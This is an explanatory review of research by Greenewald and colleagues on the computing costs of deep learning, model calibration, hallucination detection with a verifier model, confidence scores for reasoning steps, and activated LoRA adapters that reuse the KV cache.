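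The choice of curve affects the estimate even more. The team also fitted a curve on which compute grows exponentially as the error falls, and it matched the data about as well. On that curve, the first version's cost for a 5% error is $10¹⁹ instead of $10¹¹, so the data provide very little evidence about the actual cost.

A steady fall in the ImageNet error rate from 11.5% in 2020 to 5% in 2025 would have reached about 8.2% in 2022. The record that year was 9.0%, so progress was somewhat behind the trend. Nobody spent $100 billion on training an image classifier, and the team had not expected anyone to. They wrote that researchers would either find more efficient methods or abandon the problems, "and progress will languish", and they gave the cost estimates to show how much efficiency had to improve.

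Greenewald and his coauthors doubted that the known remedies for deep learning's growing computing demands would be enough. Compute rose a thousandfold between AlexNet in 2012 and NASNet-A in 2018, but better hardware accounted for only a sixfold increase. The rest came from using more processors or running them for longer, which costs more. Pruning a trained network reduces the computation needed to run it but does little to reduce the computation needed for training. The same is true of Greenewald's later work on activated LoRA.

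Four researchers discussed the article in AIhub's *Are deep learning's returns diminishing?* (2021). Stephen Hanson of Rutgers University called it "way too premature" and expected costs to fall as people learned to make networks smaller. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University called it very misleading, saying it claimed that nobody used special-purpose chips such as Google's tensor processing units. He misread the article, which counts those chips among the specialised processors already in use. Its remark about little impact so far refers to analog, neuromorphic, optical and quantum hardware.

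Dietterich agreed with much of the rest. He thought that brute-force computation was "definitely hitting diminishing returns" and that a better theory would show how to remove the waste. Sarit Kraus of Bar-Ilan University worried about the environmental impact and about students who need huge numbers of experiments to show that an idea works. Sabine Hauert of the University of Bristol pointed out that a model might save energy elsewhere, for instance through better weather forecasts that let people heat their homes less. Gwern had made a similar objection. The paper's figures count only the emissions from training, so they don't show whether a model does more harm than good.

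### Later evidence on compute and algorithms

*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* argued that progress had relied on computing power and predicted that this would become unaffordable, leaving either much greater efficiency or stagnation. Progress has not stagnated. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the research group's index of AI capabilities has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

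This counts against the broader warning that progress would slow, but it doesn't directly test the exponents. The index doesn't measure error on a fixed task, and the revision had excluded generative language models because their output has no exact right answer.

One reason is that developers kept paying for more compute. The amount used for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, according to an estimate that Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) cite in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Models also became more efficient. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. The 2020 regression made a crude allowance for time of tenfold in three years, or about 2.2-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a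 faster rate of about sixfold a year.

Gundlach and colleagues, including Thompson as a corresponding author, dispute the apparent implication that such progress weakens the case that compute was central. They tested by experiment whether better algorithms bring larger gains to developers with more compute, a possibility the 2020 paper had raised in a sentence.

They trained small language models, removing or replacing one innovation at a time, and measured how much more compute the older method needed for the same performance. Most innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped. The tested changes introduced since the LSTM, the leading language-model design before 2017, together gave a 7.9-fold gain, whereas multiplying their separate gains would give 21.7-fold.

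The replacement of the LSTM by the Transformer, the design behind current language models, behaved differently. At a modest level of performance the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute, and at a better level 29 times. The gap widens with scale, so the Transformer is worth more to someone with a larger budget. A second gain of this kind came from the "Chinchilla" rule of 2022, under which developers increase parameters and training data equally as compute grows. (The rule also supports a step in the 2020 theory, which needs parameters to grow in proportion to data but doesn't need them to outnumber it.)

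Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute, the team accounts for a 3,360-fold gain over the LSTM. The Transformer contributes a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla rule 3.7, together 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At small scales, the team can account for less than a hundredfold gain. Much of the apparently steady algorithmic progress may therefore result from steadily growing compute budgets.

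The extrapolation is the weak point because the largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of the models in question, and the 2022 revision had warned against judging large models from small ones. Other researchers interpret the historical record differently. *Algorithmic progress in language models* allowed for gains that change with scale, but found them negligible and left them out of its main model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also left them out of its main estimate, but noted that if they exist, the same innovations could raise capabilities much more at large budgets than at small ones.

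*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the bias towards large scales as conclusively shown, though the experiments are too small to be conclusive. It infers that when AI systems do AI research, even a leap in the quality of algorithms would, in the extreme case, bring only limited progress until developers had enough compute to use it.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the 2020 paper was correct about reliance on compute, but for a more fundamental reason than its regression could show. Its two ways to avoid rising costs are also less separate than they seemed, because some of the best efficiency gains are available only to developers who keep spending. Smaller developers benefit less from these gains, so the paper's warning about unaffordable progress applies more to them than to the largest companies.

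## Experiments on the reliability and running cost of language models

In recent papers, Greenewald and colleagues at IBM, MIT and elsewhere mostly try to make small language models more useful by detecting when they are likely to be wrong and by making them cheaper to run. The evidence comes mainly from controlled comparisons, which measure the difference between two methods on the same questions. These comparisons are better evidence of cause than the 2020 regression on computing power, but they cover only the models and tasks tested.

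### Calibration and preference training

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. A common measure, the expected calibration error (ECE), groups answers by confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 80% confidence, of which 60 are right, and 300 at 50% confidence, of which 150 are right. The gaps are 20 points and zero, so the ECE is 0.05. A model that stated 52.5% confidence every time would have an ECE of zero on the same answers, although its confidence would not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

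Temperature scaling, a standard way to correct a model's confidence in its answers, divides the raw scores for the possible answers by a number, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. If two answers have raw scores of 2 and 0, the first gets a probability of 88%. A temperature of 2 lowers this to 73%. Choosing the temperature normally requires labelled examples from the task. In *Thermometer* (2024), Maohao Shen, Greenewald and four others avoided this by training an auxiliary model on many labelled tasks. This model predicts the temperature for a new, unlabelled task from the language model's internal features.

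*Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for preference training, which adjusts a model towards the answers people prefer. Most methods need a preferred and a rejected answer to the same question. This one works with unpaired answers and tries to make the whole distribution of rewards for preferred answers exceed the distribution for rejected ones. If the preferred answers have rewards of 1, 4 and 6 and the rejected ones 2, 3 and 5, the preferred average is higher, but the lowest preferred reward is still below the lowest rejected one, and training penalises that shortfall. Because rewards are single numbers, sorting both lists and matching them in order solves the optimal transport problem. Models with seven billion parameters trained this way were among the best of their size in 2024.

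### Detecting hallucinations with a second model

Thermometer needs a model's internal features, which many commercial services do not provide. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) looked for hallucinations (plausible but false statements) using only the text of the model's answers.

The usual approach is to ask a model the same question several times, with a setting that makes its answers more varied. The answers tend to differ more when the model has not learned the correct one. Xue and colleagues drew ten answers per question and used a smaller language model to score how far each answer implied each of the others. They measured inconsistency as one minus the average score.

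To see how much such methods could improve, they trained a neural network on labelled examples to predict hallucinations from the full table of scores. The best existing methods did almost as well. This suggests that methods based on self-consistency can't get much better, although a different network might have outperformed this one.

They then added a second model, the verifier, and measured how well its answers agreed with those of the first. This improved detection even when the verifier was the weaker model. But if the verifier has 70 billion parameters and the first model has seven billion, checking every question adds ten times the original computation. The team therefore used two thresholds, so that the method accepts very consistent answers, rejects very inconsistent ones, and uses the verifier only for those in between.

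The team tested 20 pairs of models on three sets of factual questions, using GPT-4 to judge which answers were false. Using Llama 3 70B as the verifier on every question raised the area under the curve (the measure used for the seizure warnings in the dissertation) by 0.07 to 0.1. Using it on 72% to 86.5% of questions, depending on the dataset, kept 95% of that gain. This is a modest saving of 13.5% to 28% of the verifier's computation. In the ten-times example, even the larger saving leaves 7.2 times the original computation. The method is more practical with a verifier that needs less computation, such as Mixtral, which uses only 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word). Mixtral did especially well when computation was tightly limited.

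Setting the thresholds requires a validation set of questions with known answers. The team proved a guarantee on how well these thresholds work on new questions, but it is loose. With 20 candidate values for each threshold and 200 examples each of true and false answers, it allows the area under the curve to fall by 0.35, several times the gain from the verifier. In the experiments, though, thresholds chosen on one set of 400 questions worked nearly as well on another.

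A more basic limitation is that if a model has learned a false fact and repeats it in all ten answers, the method accepts the answer without consulting the verifier. The tests also cover only short factual answers, where it is fairly easy to tell whether two answers agree. Xue and colleagues expect similar results for other kinds of text but did not test this.

### Overconfident scores for reasoning steps

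Many systems improve a model's answers to hard problems by generating several solutions and choosing the best. A process reward model helps by scoring each step of a solution. Developers often read the score as the probability that continuing from that step will lead to a correct answer. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) found that these scores are often much too high.

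They estimated the true probability by having the language model finish each partial solution many times and counting the correct results. They compared these estimates with the scores from a leading small reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems that resembles the data they later used for calibration, and on harder problems from the AIME competition. The overconfidence was worst for weak models and hard problems. One reason is that the chance of success depends on which model will finish the solution, and the reward model doesn't have that information.

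Park and colleagues retrained the reward model's output layer on partial solutions to 500 other problems. They used quantile regression, which predicts a chosen point in the range of likely values instead of an average. The 10% quantile, for example, is a cautious estimate because the true probability should fall below it only about one time in ten.

For AIME solutions by R1-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, calibration cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.51 to 0.07. Temperature scaling and two other standard corrections did less well because they adjust the scores for every problem by the same rule. The drop in ECE from 0.24 to 0.004 for Llama 3.2 1B on AIME is less impressive than it looks, because that model solves only about 0.4% of the problems, so a prediction close to zero is nearly always right. On MATH500 the gains were smaller, and for two of the six models a variant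 of the ECE that weights all groups equally got slightly worse.

Calibrated scores can help decide how much computation a question deserves. If each attempt has an independent probability p of being correct, the number of attempts needed for a probability C of at least one correct answer is

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up.

For C = 0.99, a question with p = 0.5 needs seven attempts and one with p = 0.1 needs 44. If the reward model overestimates p as 0.9 when it is 0.1, the formula allows only two attempts, which have a 19% chance of including a correct answer.

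The team compared this rule, using the 10% quantile for p and a maximum of 64 attempts, with a fixed 64 attempts per question. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 69.7% of the problems with a single attempt and 76.6% with 64. The adaptive rule reached 75.4% with about a quarter of the attempts. With uncalibrated scores, the rule allowed barely more than one attempt per question, and accuracy hardly improved.

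The accuracy of 75.4% is well short of the 99% target. The formula only makes it likely that at least one attempt is correct, and the reward model still has to select it. On AIME, the rule used 91% to 100% of the full budget, so it saved little. Accuracy rose for some models and fell for others, in the worst case from 26.7% to 18.0%, a difference of about five problems out of only 60.

The results were better for beam search, which extends several partial solutions a step at a time and keeps the most promising. On MATH500 with R1-Qwen-7B, one adaptive version solved 87.4% of the problems, compared with 82.8% for the fixed version, and used 37% as much computation. Park and colleagues do not claim that the adaptive rule beats every fixed budget. Its advantage is that it works without knowing in advance how hard the questions will be. The rule used about a quarter as many attempts on the easiest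 MATH500 problems as on the hardest. Saving computation on easier questions partly addresses the steep rise in computing requirements that the 2020 study described.

### How activated LoRA reuses earlier work

Activated LoRA (aLoRA) lowers running costs by letting specialised versions of a model reuse computation that the original model has already done. Greenewald and colleagues presented it in the main track of NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

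A language model has many layers. In each attention layer it computes a query, a key and a value for every token, each of them a list of numbers. To process a token, the model compares its query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones. It then averages their values, giving more weight to those whose keys match best. If xᵢ is what the layer receives for token i, and W^K and W^V are matrices of trained weights, the key and value are

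Kᵢ = xᵢ W^K and Vᵢ = xᵢ W^V.

Later tokens do not change the keys and values of earlier tokens, so the model stores these in a KV cache and computes keys and values only for the newest token at each step.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheap way to specialise a model. It leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition, Δ, to each chosen matrix. The addition is the product of two thin matrices, whose width is the rank. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, but an addition of rank 8 takes only 65,536. With LoRA, the keys and values become

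Kᵢ = xᵢ (W^K + Δ^K) and Vᵢ = xᵢ (W^V + Δ^V).

A system might use the original model to answer a question about a long document, then switch to a version specialised with a LoRA adapter to check the answer. The adapter can't use the cached keys and values because they came from the original weights. Each layer feeds the next, so the whole text has to go through every layer again, and this happens separately for each adapter.

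Activated LoRA changes the weights only from the point where the system invokes the adapter:

| | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens before invocation | xᵢ W^K | xᵢ W^V |
| Tokens from invocation onwards | xᵢ (W^K + Δ^K) | xᵢ (W^V + Δ^V) |

Queries follow the same rule. A short sequence of tokens, such as a label containing the word "certainty", marks where the adapter turns on. Before that point, the first layer gives the same results with or without the adapter, so the second layer receives the same inputs and also gives the same results, and so on through the model. The adapter can therefore use the existing cache without approximation.

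The original model and other adapters can also reuse the cache for a prompt that an adapter has checked first. They cannot reuse the cache for text the adapter wrote, because that text came after the switch to the adapter. Little text has to be recomputed when the adapter's output is a score or a single word.

Greenewald and colleagues compare the computation needed to produce the adapter's first token. If T tokens are in the cache and n are new, LoRA takes on the order of (T + n)² operations and aLoRA on the order of T × n. With 10,000 cached tokens and 20 new ones, LoRA takes about 100 million operations and aLoRA about 200,000, or 500 times fewer. These figures leave out constants such as the number of layers, so they indicate only scale. LoRA also needs more memory. Five LoRA adapters would need to store keys and values for an extra 50,100 tokens, compared with 100 for five aLoRA adapters.

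### Speed and accuracy compared with LoRA

The measured gains are smaller. The team tested seven models with up to 14 billion parameters. Each model wrote a 256-token answer, and adapters then wrote 16-token evaluations of it. The evaluation step was two to seven times faster with aLoRA than with LoRA for 250-token prompts, and up to 35 times faster for longer ones. The test slightly favoured LoRA because its adapters had a rank of 8, compared with 32 for aLoRA.

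Most of the gap between 500 and 35 arises because the theoretical ratio covers only the work before the first token, and both methods then have to write the evaluation one token at a time. If processing the context takes 34 times as long as writing the evaluation, eliminating that processing makes the step only 35 times faster. Fixed overhead also reduces the gain, and because graphics processors handle thousands of tokens in parallel, processing 20 tokens takes much more than a five-hundredth of the time for 10,000. The gain for the whole sequence is smaller still because the sequence includes the time the original model takes to write its answer.

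The team also compared the accuracy of LoRA and aLoRA adapters, training both kinds for seven tasks on four models, with 1,120 training runs in all. The median difference was zero, and the mean was 0.6 percentage points in favour of LoRA. The difference was not statistically significant, but the results vary too much to show that the methods are equally good. Two of the tasks had fewer than 20 test questions each. Llama 3.1 8B scored 86% with LoRA and 35% with aLoRA on one Hindi writing task, but 52% with LoRA and 89% with aLoRA on a task of writing questions about social situations.

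The average also combines different results for two kinds of task. aLoRA was 3.1 points better on multiple-choice tasks but 5.4 points worse on tasks with free-form answers, mostly because of two poor results on the Hindi task.

A more useful test compared aLoRA with carefully built LoRA adapters for IBM's Granite 3.2 8B. Some of these adapters are for retrieval-augmented generation, where a model answers using documents found by a search.

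| Task | Measure | LoRA | aLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring certainty | average error on a ten-step scale (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Judging whether documents can answer a question (two datasets) | weighted F1 | 77.4 and 86.1 | 82.2 and 86.2 |
| Rewriting a query for search | share of relevant passages in the top five | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Detecting attempts to bypass safety rules | accuracy | 94.3% | 92.5% |

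Most of the differences are small, but the last one could matter in practice. LoRA missed 10.2% of the attacks and aLoRA missed 13.7%, about a third more.

The certainty adapter builds on Thermometer. The team first trained a small network to predict from the model's internal state whether an answer was correct, then calibrated it to an ECE of 0.02. The adapter learned to reproduce those predictions as a score from 5% to 95%. The error in the table measures how well the adapter copied them and does not directly test whether its own scores are calibrated.

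Activated LoRA (aLoRA) sometimes needs a higher rank to match LoRA. An ordinary adapter can change the keys and values of the context to prepare the information its task needs, whereas an aLoRA adapter has to extract that information from a general-purpose representation. In their NeurIPS poster, the team hypothesizes that modern models represent context in a "universal-like" way that suits many tasks. The accuracy results fit this hypothesis but do not test it directly. A rank of 32 was enough in most experiments, and the adapters remain tiny compared with the model.

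### From the method to working systems

The team contributed aLoRA to PEFT, Hugging Face's widely used library for training adapters, but PEFT runs models slowly. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (Li, Greenewald and colleagues, December 2025) describes a faster implementation, built at MIT and IBM on vLLM, open-source software for serving language models to many users.

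vLLM divides its cache into blocks and labels each according to its tokens, the blocks before it and the adapter in use. Blocks from the original model and an adapter therefore never match, even when they hold the same keys and values. Li and colleagues removed the adapter from the label for blocks before the invocation point. With 1,024-token prompts, aLoRA then found 84% of what it needed in the cache, while LoRA found nothing.

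With prompts of about 65,000 tokens, the adapter step was up to 58 times faster than LoRA on unmodified vLLM, and the first token arrived over 100 times sooner. The models had 8 to 123 billion parameters, and the larger ones gained more. Processing the prompt was at most 45 times faster, so part of the gain came from shorter queues, since each long prompt under LoRA delays the requests behind it.

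The advantage shrinks when the cache fills up. In a test where requests arrived at random, long prompts and high arrival rates caused new blocks to overwrite old ones before an adapter could reuse them. An operator would have to distribute requests across machines carefully to keep the full benefit. The team used random prompts and adapters, which is reasonable for measuring speed but does not show how much a real application would gain.

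Other researchers have since looked for ways to avoid the recomputation. *ForkKV* (2026) splits the cache into a part from the original model and one for each adapter's changes. *LiveLoRA* (2026) deals with the related problem of carrying a cache over when an adapter's weights change during a session.

A simpler option is to give an ordinary LoRA adapter the original model's cache and accept the mismatch. In *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters*, Rajput (2026) tried this on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. With 8,000 tokens of context, the first token took 30 milliseconds instead of 486, not counting the time needed to build the cache once. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 54.4% to 49.8%, but a second adapter trained from a different starting point lost only 0.8 points, which could be due to chance. On questions about a text, reuse made no clear difference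 with 700 tokens of context but lowered scores by 4.5 to 6.6 points with longer contexts.

Much of aLoRA's speed is therefore available without special training, at some risk to accuracy. It is still unclear whether aLoRA avoids that loss of accuracy in the same setting. Rajput's aLoRA adapter did worse than the ordinary one, but Rajput had not verified that the aLoRA adapter activated correctly and draws no conclusion from the comparison.

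IBM has built aLoRA into its own software. IBM's *granite switch 3b prev* (2026), the page for one of the released models, gives a release date of 5 May 2026. The model combines Granite 4.1 3B with 12 adapters for jobs such as rewriting queries and checking safety, and there are also versions with 8 and 30 billion parameters. According to IBM's *Granite Switch*, each adapter has its own control token and takes effect from the point where that token appears in the text. All the adapters read the same cache from the original model. Different teams can therefore train adapters separately and combine them later.

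IBM's promise of "no memory or latency overhead" is overstated, because each adapter still has to process its new tokens and store their keys and values. In a demonstration on the same hardware, the aLoRA version finished 20 of 32 queries while the LoRA version was still waiting.

IBM Research's *Building AI more like software* reports that an adapter for checking whether an answer meets a set of requirements raised Granite 4.1 3B's balanced accuracy from 51% to 84%. Guessing would score 50% on this yes-or-no task, so the model could barely do it from a prompt alone. The result is good evidence that adapters are worth using with small models, but it doesn't show how aLoRA compares with LoRA, because the comparison was between an adapter and prompting.
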